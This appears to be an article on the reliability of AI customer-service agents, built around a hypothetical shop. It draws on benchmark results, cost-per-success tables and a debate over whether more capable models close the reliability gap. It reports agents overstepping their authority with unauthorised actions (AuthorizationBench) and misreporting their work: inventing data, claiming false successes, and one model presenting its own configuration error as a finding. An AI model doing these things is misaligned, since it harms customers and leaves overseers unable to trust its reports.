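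The method also raised the pass@1 of two other Qwen models, from 32.9% to 53.2% and from 5.7% to 13.3%, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke. It is less clear how far the gain extends to different kinds of work. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's blog post says the benchmark covers different kinds of work from the training tasks, but the code's documentation says it covers the same kinds. Outsiders can't check which is right because the training tasks aren't public.

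The shop could try this only with a model it can train, and Microsoft used 24 high-end graphics chips for its training. The shop would also need separate tasks for training and testing. Most of ThinkingBox's checks don't cover what the agent tells the customer, so training on similar checks would do little to stop an agent from inventing delivery dates. Even after training, the model failed at least once on 400 of the 507 tasks.

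### The price of a dependable task

A cheap model can become expensive if it succeeds only some of the time. Li and colleagues compared the cost per successful attempt with the cost per task that the model passed all 20 times, dividing the estimated price of all 10,140 attempts by each count.

| Model | Cost of all attempts | Cost per success | Cost per task passed 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
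| GPT-5.6 Sol | $800 | $0.13 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $544 | $0.14 | $33.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | $0.29 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | $0.48 | $13.30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol costs the least per success, and GPT-5.4 costs the least per dependable task, meaning a task the model passed every time. Kimi-K2.6 costs almost as little per success as either, but it passed only 16 tasks every time, so its cost per dependable task is five times that of GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra ranks eighth of 18 models on cost per success and second on cost per dependable task.

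The last column shows the cost of the whole test divided by the number of dependable tasks it found, so it isn't the price of handling a future request. The estimates use public prices from September 2026 and leave out the costs of the simulated customer, the servers and the harm that failures cause.

For the shop, the cost of colleagues' time may matter more. Suppose its requests were like ThinkingBox's tasks, and it gave the agent only the kinds that a model had passed all 20 times, leaving the rest to colleagues at $4 each. The average cost per request would be about $3.01 with GPT-5.4 and $2.25 with either GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5, because those two models could handle far more of the requests. This assumes that the shop can recognise each kind of request in advance and that 20 successes are enough to trust a model with it, but they aren't enough when mistakes are costly.

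### Deciding the right outcome and keeping tests current

A terminal-state check works only if somebody knows what the records should look like. Each ThinkingBox task has a single correct final state. Li and colleagues left out tasks with several defensible ones, but the shop's customers will still bring them. If a regular customer reports a cracked kettle on day 31, one manager might refuse and another might offer a voucher. The check can accept both outcomes only if the shop has decided that both are acceptable.

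The right outcome can also be hard to see from the conversation. In one ThinkingBox task, a customer asks about a ticket for a missing package. The agent finds the ticket and reports its status, and the customer replies, "Thanks, that solves it." The attempt still fails because the agent left the ticket open, and company policy requires putting such tickets on hold while the carrier investigates. A reviewer who read only the conversation would probably have passed the agent.

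When the policy changes, the expected outcomes have to change too. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, every existing test case with a delivery between 15 and 30 days ago will mark the wrong decision as correct. New products and tools cause the same problem. Setting a fixed date inside each test keeps cases from going out of date as time passes, but not when policies, products or tools change.

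Adding a test case for each real failure helps the suite catch old mistakes, but the suite gradually fills with requests the agent once got wrong. To estimate how often the agent fails now, the shop still needs a random sample of current conversations. Checking 200 of them at five minutes each takes a colleague about 17 hours.

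## Do more capable models close the gap?

Tests and limits take up the shop's money and staff time. If next year's model would handle the cracked kettle correctly without them, the shop might prefer to wait for it. Whether waiting makes sense depends on why agents are unreliable.

One view is that agents are unreliable because their models aren't capable enough. An agent that cancels the tea tin has misread the situation, and a better model would do this less often. It would also be more likely to detect that a lookup returned nothing usable, or that two payments of €70 together exceed a €100 limit. If so, developers don't need a separate fix for each kind of failure, because each new model makes all of them less common.

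Progress on the Remote Labor Index supports this view. The index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project, such as a graphic design or a web app, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also ran in better harnesses, so the models themselves account for only part of the improvement.

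The other view is that reliability is a separate property that needs its own work. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, made a well-known version of this argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. A demo needs only the first nine, and Karpathy argues that each further nine takes as much effort as the last.

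With 20,000 requests a month, the shop would have 2,000 failures at one nine of reliability (90%), 200 at two (99%) and 20 at three (99.9%). Moving from two nines to three takes as much work as moving from one to two, but prevents only a tenth as many failures.

This is a rule of thumb from self-driving cars, not a measurement, and it's less pessimistic than it sounds. If each nine takes the same effort, steady work cuts failures tenfold at regular intervals. The rule also doesn't settle whether improving the models counts as that work or whether someone has to do it separately. In 2025 Karpathy thought agents lacked basic abilities, such as learning continually and using a computer well, so he also agreed with part of the first view.

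### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the most direct test of the two views. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each model attempted two sets of tasks five times. One set was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench without known errors. The other was 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web, working with files and combining what they find. The researchers then calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions:

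| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much of the success rate survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines the two |
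| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the question of whether a request that worked today will work tomorrow:

C_out = (1/T) × sum over tasks of (2p − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails therefore scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A kettle request that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04.

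The three imaginary agents all have a pass@1 of 75%, but they would score differently on this metric. The agent with the same chance of success on every task would score 0.25, the one whose results varied on only half the tasks would score 0.5, and the one whose results never varied would score 1. Failing a task predictably counts as much as succeeding predictably, so the metric is only useful alongside the success rate.

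The study's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1%.

### What changed in 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose much less, improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour is easier to achieve in a closed system with a fixed set of tools than on the open web.

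The gap is more striking because part of the reliability score can rise with accuracy alone. The predictability component is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome, so an agent that always claims to be 100% sure would score exactly its success rate.

Some dimensions improved more than others. Newer models, particularly Claude models, were better calibrated, and the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, similar to refunding €50 for a €38 kettle.

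Consistency barely improved. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but the order and outcomes varied. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Temperature settings may explain some of the flat trend. The researchers ran models at temperature 0 where they could. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their defaults. These models are more common among the newer releases, so the newer group probably ran with more randomness. The comparison may therefore understate how much consistency improved.

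Rewording the instructions lowered performance more than tool faults did. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, several models did markedly worse on the rewritten tasks. Most of the leading models did only slightly worse on the airline tasks, where even a clumsy request can match only a few tool calls. The shop's agent has five tools, so its results would probably be closer to the airline results than to the GAIA ones.

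The tool faults had little effect, but they were mild. The software made 20% of calls fail at first, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If it worked as the paper's code outline describes, only 10.5% of the faults reached the agent, or about one call in 48. Most of those were visible errors, such as timeouts and rate limits. Empty, malformed and incomplete results, which are more likely to lead an agent to invent data, made up a tenth of the faults and would have reached it in about one call in 500. The comparison is good evidence that models cope with occasional visible errors, but weak evidence of how they handle faults that look like success.

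The study's researchers acknowledge other limits. Each benchmark ran in a single harness, and a different one could change the results. With only 26 airline tasks, one task changes a model's score by almost four percentage points. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, and it did little better than chance when Advani asked it to recognise false successes. Finding broken rules is a different task, so its safety judgements aren't necessarily as poor, but I would trust the large differences between models more than the small ones.

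### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

The Princeton researchers argue that reliability needs separate attention even as models become more capable. They accept that capability would deliver reliability in a perfect agent, which would be consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain every time, but they call this argument "practically vacuous" for current agents. Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on a fixed set of tasks or on different tasks each time. The researchers also expect accuracy to stay well below 100%, because the field keeps designing harder benchmarks.

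The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because benchmarks get harder, while a request to refund a cracked kettle stays about as hard as it was. A model could be far from perfect on the newest benchmark and still handle the shop's requests almost perfectly.

High accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be, even if it still makes some mistakes. Under the study's formula, an agent that succeeds 66% of the time could score as low as 0.10 for outcome consistency. The lowest possible score is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Greater capability would therefore solve most of the consistency problem if it brought the agent to 99% accuracy on its actual work. The shop would still have 200 failures a month, and their cost would depend on which requests they affected.

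Some failures would remain even with a perfect model, because it couldn't tell a lost refund request from a slow one or apply a rule the shop hasn't decided on.

### Newer models on the same 507 tasks

ThinkingBox allows a comparison between generations because every model gets the same instructions, tools and checks. These are the average success rates that Li and colleagues report for two pairs of models:

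| Organisation | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shop | 68.62% | 80.71% | 76.33% | 71.73% |
| Car insurer | 8.30% | 65.80% | 62.65% | 46.55% |
| Booking company | 21.11% | 49.95% | 68.12% | 55.87% |
| Bank support desk | 35.67% | 70.62% | 65.34% | 60.87% |
| Consultancy support desk | 27.82% | 66.19% | 54.60% | 56.83% |
| All tasks | 32.09% | 66.50% | 65.36% | 58.31% |

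The Claude results are the best evidence here for the view that more capable models close the gap. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.6 at all five organisations and failed about half as often overall. A company that had tried Opus 4.6 on insurance work and given up would have found Opus 5 useful without changing anything else.

In Karpathy's terms, though, halving the failure rate adds only about 0.3 of a nine. If each new generation halved it again, Anthropic would need between three and four more generations to get from 33.5% failures to 3.35%, and as many again to reach 0.335%. That pace may not hold, and the shop's own requests may be easier than these tasks.

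The OpenAI results fit the capability view less well. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of general capability soon after its release. On ThinkingBox, it scored seven points below the older GPT-5.4. The standard error is about two points for each model, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the gap came from the insurer and the booking company.

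GPT-6 Astra was also much more consistent than GPT-5.4. On 75% of the tasks, it either succeeded on all 20 attempts or failed on all 20, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy and consistency moved in opposite directions, as they sometimes would if they are separate properties. The flat trend in the Princeton study, which doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, may therefore not apply to the newest models.

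Progress on one kind of work doesn't necessarily carry over to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 58.31% compared with 61.91%.

Comparing two releases can't settle the dispute by itself, because a new model usually differs from the old one in more than general capability. Its developer may also have trained it specifically to follow policies or recover from tool errors, and outsiders can't see how much of the gain came from that. The Princeton researchers suspect that targeted training caused the gains in calibration and safety, but they can't confirm it. Such training can matter, as when Microsoft's training on terminal-state checks lifted the small Qwen3.8-27B above GPT-6 Astra on ThinkingBox.

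### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

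In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes.

One of the mistakes resembles the shop's problem with wrong data. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It misunderstood what caused these failures and reported them as an important finding about the models.

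*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six recent models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the index.

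If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained nothing. Both companies' models rose on the capability index over that period. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1 in October. Higher scores on general benchmarks therefore accompanied better work from Anthropic's model but not from OpenAI's.

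Hong also found that the models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. That would be a problem for a shop that relied on an agent to review refunds the agent itself had made.

The scores may understate progress, because Epoch drops tasks that models have learned to do. It removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. At least in October, the test also measured the quality of single attempts, so it didn't measure how consistent the models were. A model that usually does acceptable work may be good enough to make charts that somebody checks before publication, but not to issue refunds that nobody checks.

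Some users say the mistakes that remain are of a different kind. Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its release and writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. This is one experienced user's impression rather than a count of failures. Zhu and colleagues found frequent false success in the fairly recent Claude Sonnet 5 when users put it under pressure, so it would be worth repeating their test with Fable 5.2 before assuming that the problem has gone.

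### Work that a program can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. One plausible reason is that developers can reward a model automatically when a program can check its answer, as with a mathematical proof or a set of final records, but can't reward good judgement as easily.

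Epoch's results fit this pattern. The leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks such as designing an informative experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Princeton study, so their argument isn't independent support for its conclusions. Epoch's test is separate from that study.

The shop's work contains both kinds of task. A program can check whether the agent refunded €38 for the right kettle, so such mistakes should become rarer fairly quickly. It's harder to check whether a reply misled the customer, or whether an unusual request falls within the spirit of the policy. More thinking time may not help agents much to stay within their authority, since higher reasoning effort made almost no difference to overstepping in AuthorizationBench.

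However, models can fail often even on tasks whose results can be checked. The best model failed a third of its attempts at ThinkingBox tasks, all of which have final records that a program can inspect.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the pace of progress in capabilities. For the shop, that change includes writing clearer tool descriptions, deciding how to handle awkward refund cases and giving the payment system a way to recognise repeated requests. A better model can help with this work, but someone at the shop still has to decide what the agent may do.

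### Fewer failures, larger losses

Better models may also lead companies to give agents riskier work. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a month and gets 5% of them wrong. The shop loses an average of €40 per mistake, or €2,000 a month. A new model gets only 1% wrong, so the shop raises the refund limit from €100 to €1,000, and the average loss per mistake grows to €400. The agent now makes 10 mistakes a month instead of 50, but the monthly loss has doubled to €4,000.

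Removing human checks can cancel out an improvement in the same way. If a colleague used to catch 40 of the 50 wrong refunds, 10 went through. If the shop stops checking because the new model makes only 10 mistakes, 10 still go through.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Measuring it would require records of what companies let their agents do before and after each upgrade, along with their losses. But Pan and colleagues found that teams get unreliable agents into production by restricting them, so a team with a more reliable agent has a clear incentive to relax those restrictions. Epoch's partly automated charts are a harmless example of a company handing work to a model once the model can do it.

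Standard benchmarks would not show the effect because their tasks stay the same. In the Princeton study, serious violations were rare among the newest models, but every model handled the same airline bookings. The researchers recommend requiring more reliability as an agent gains autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works on its own.

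A model might compensate by being more careful when more is at stake. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra adjusts its caution to the risk, and reports that it caused fewer harmful or unwanted outcomes than the other leading models in a computer-use test designed to provoke such outcomes. But in AuthorizationBench, agents took unauthorised actions about as often when those actions did direct harm as when they didn't. The shop therefore can't count on the agent to be more careful when its refund limit is higher.

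The shop can control this risk by raising limits more slowly than failures fall. If a new model makes a fifth as many mistakes on the shop's own requests, the average loss per mistake can grow up to fivefold before total losses exceed their old level. The shop would need to measure the new failure rate first. A limit on the largest single refund would still matter, because one very expensive mistake can cost more than many small ones.
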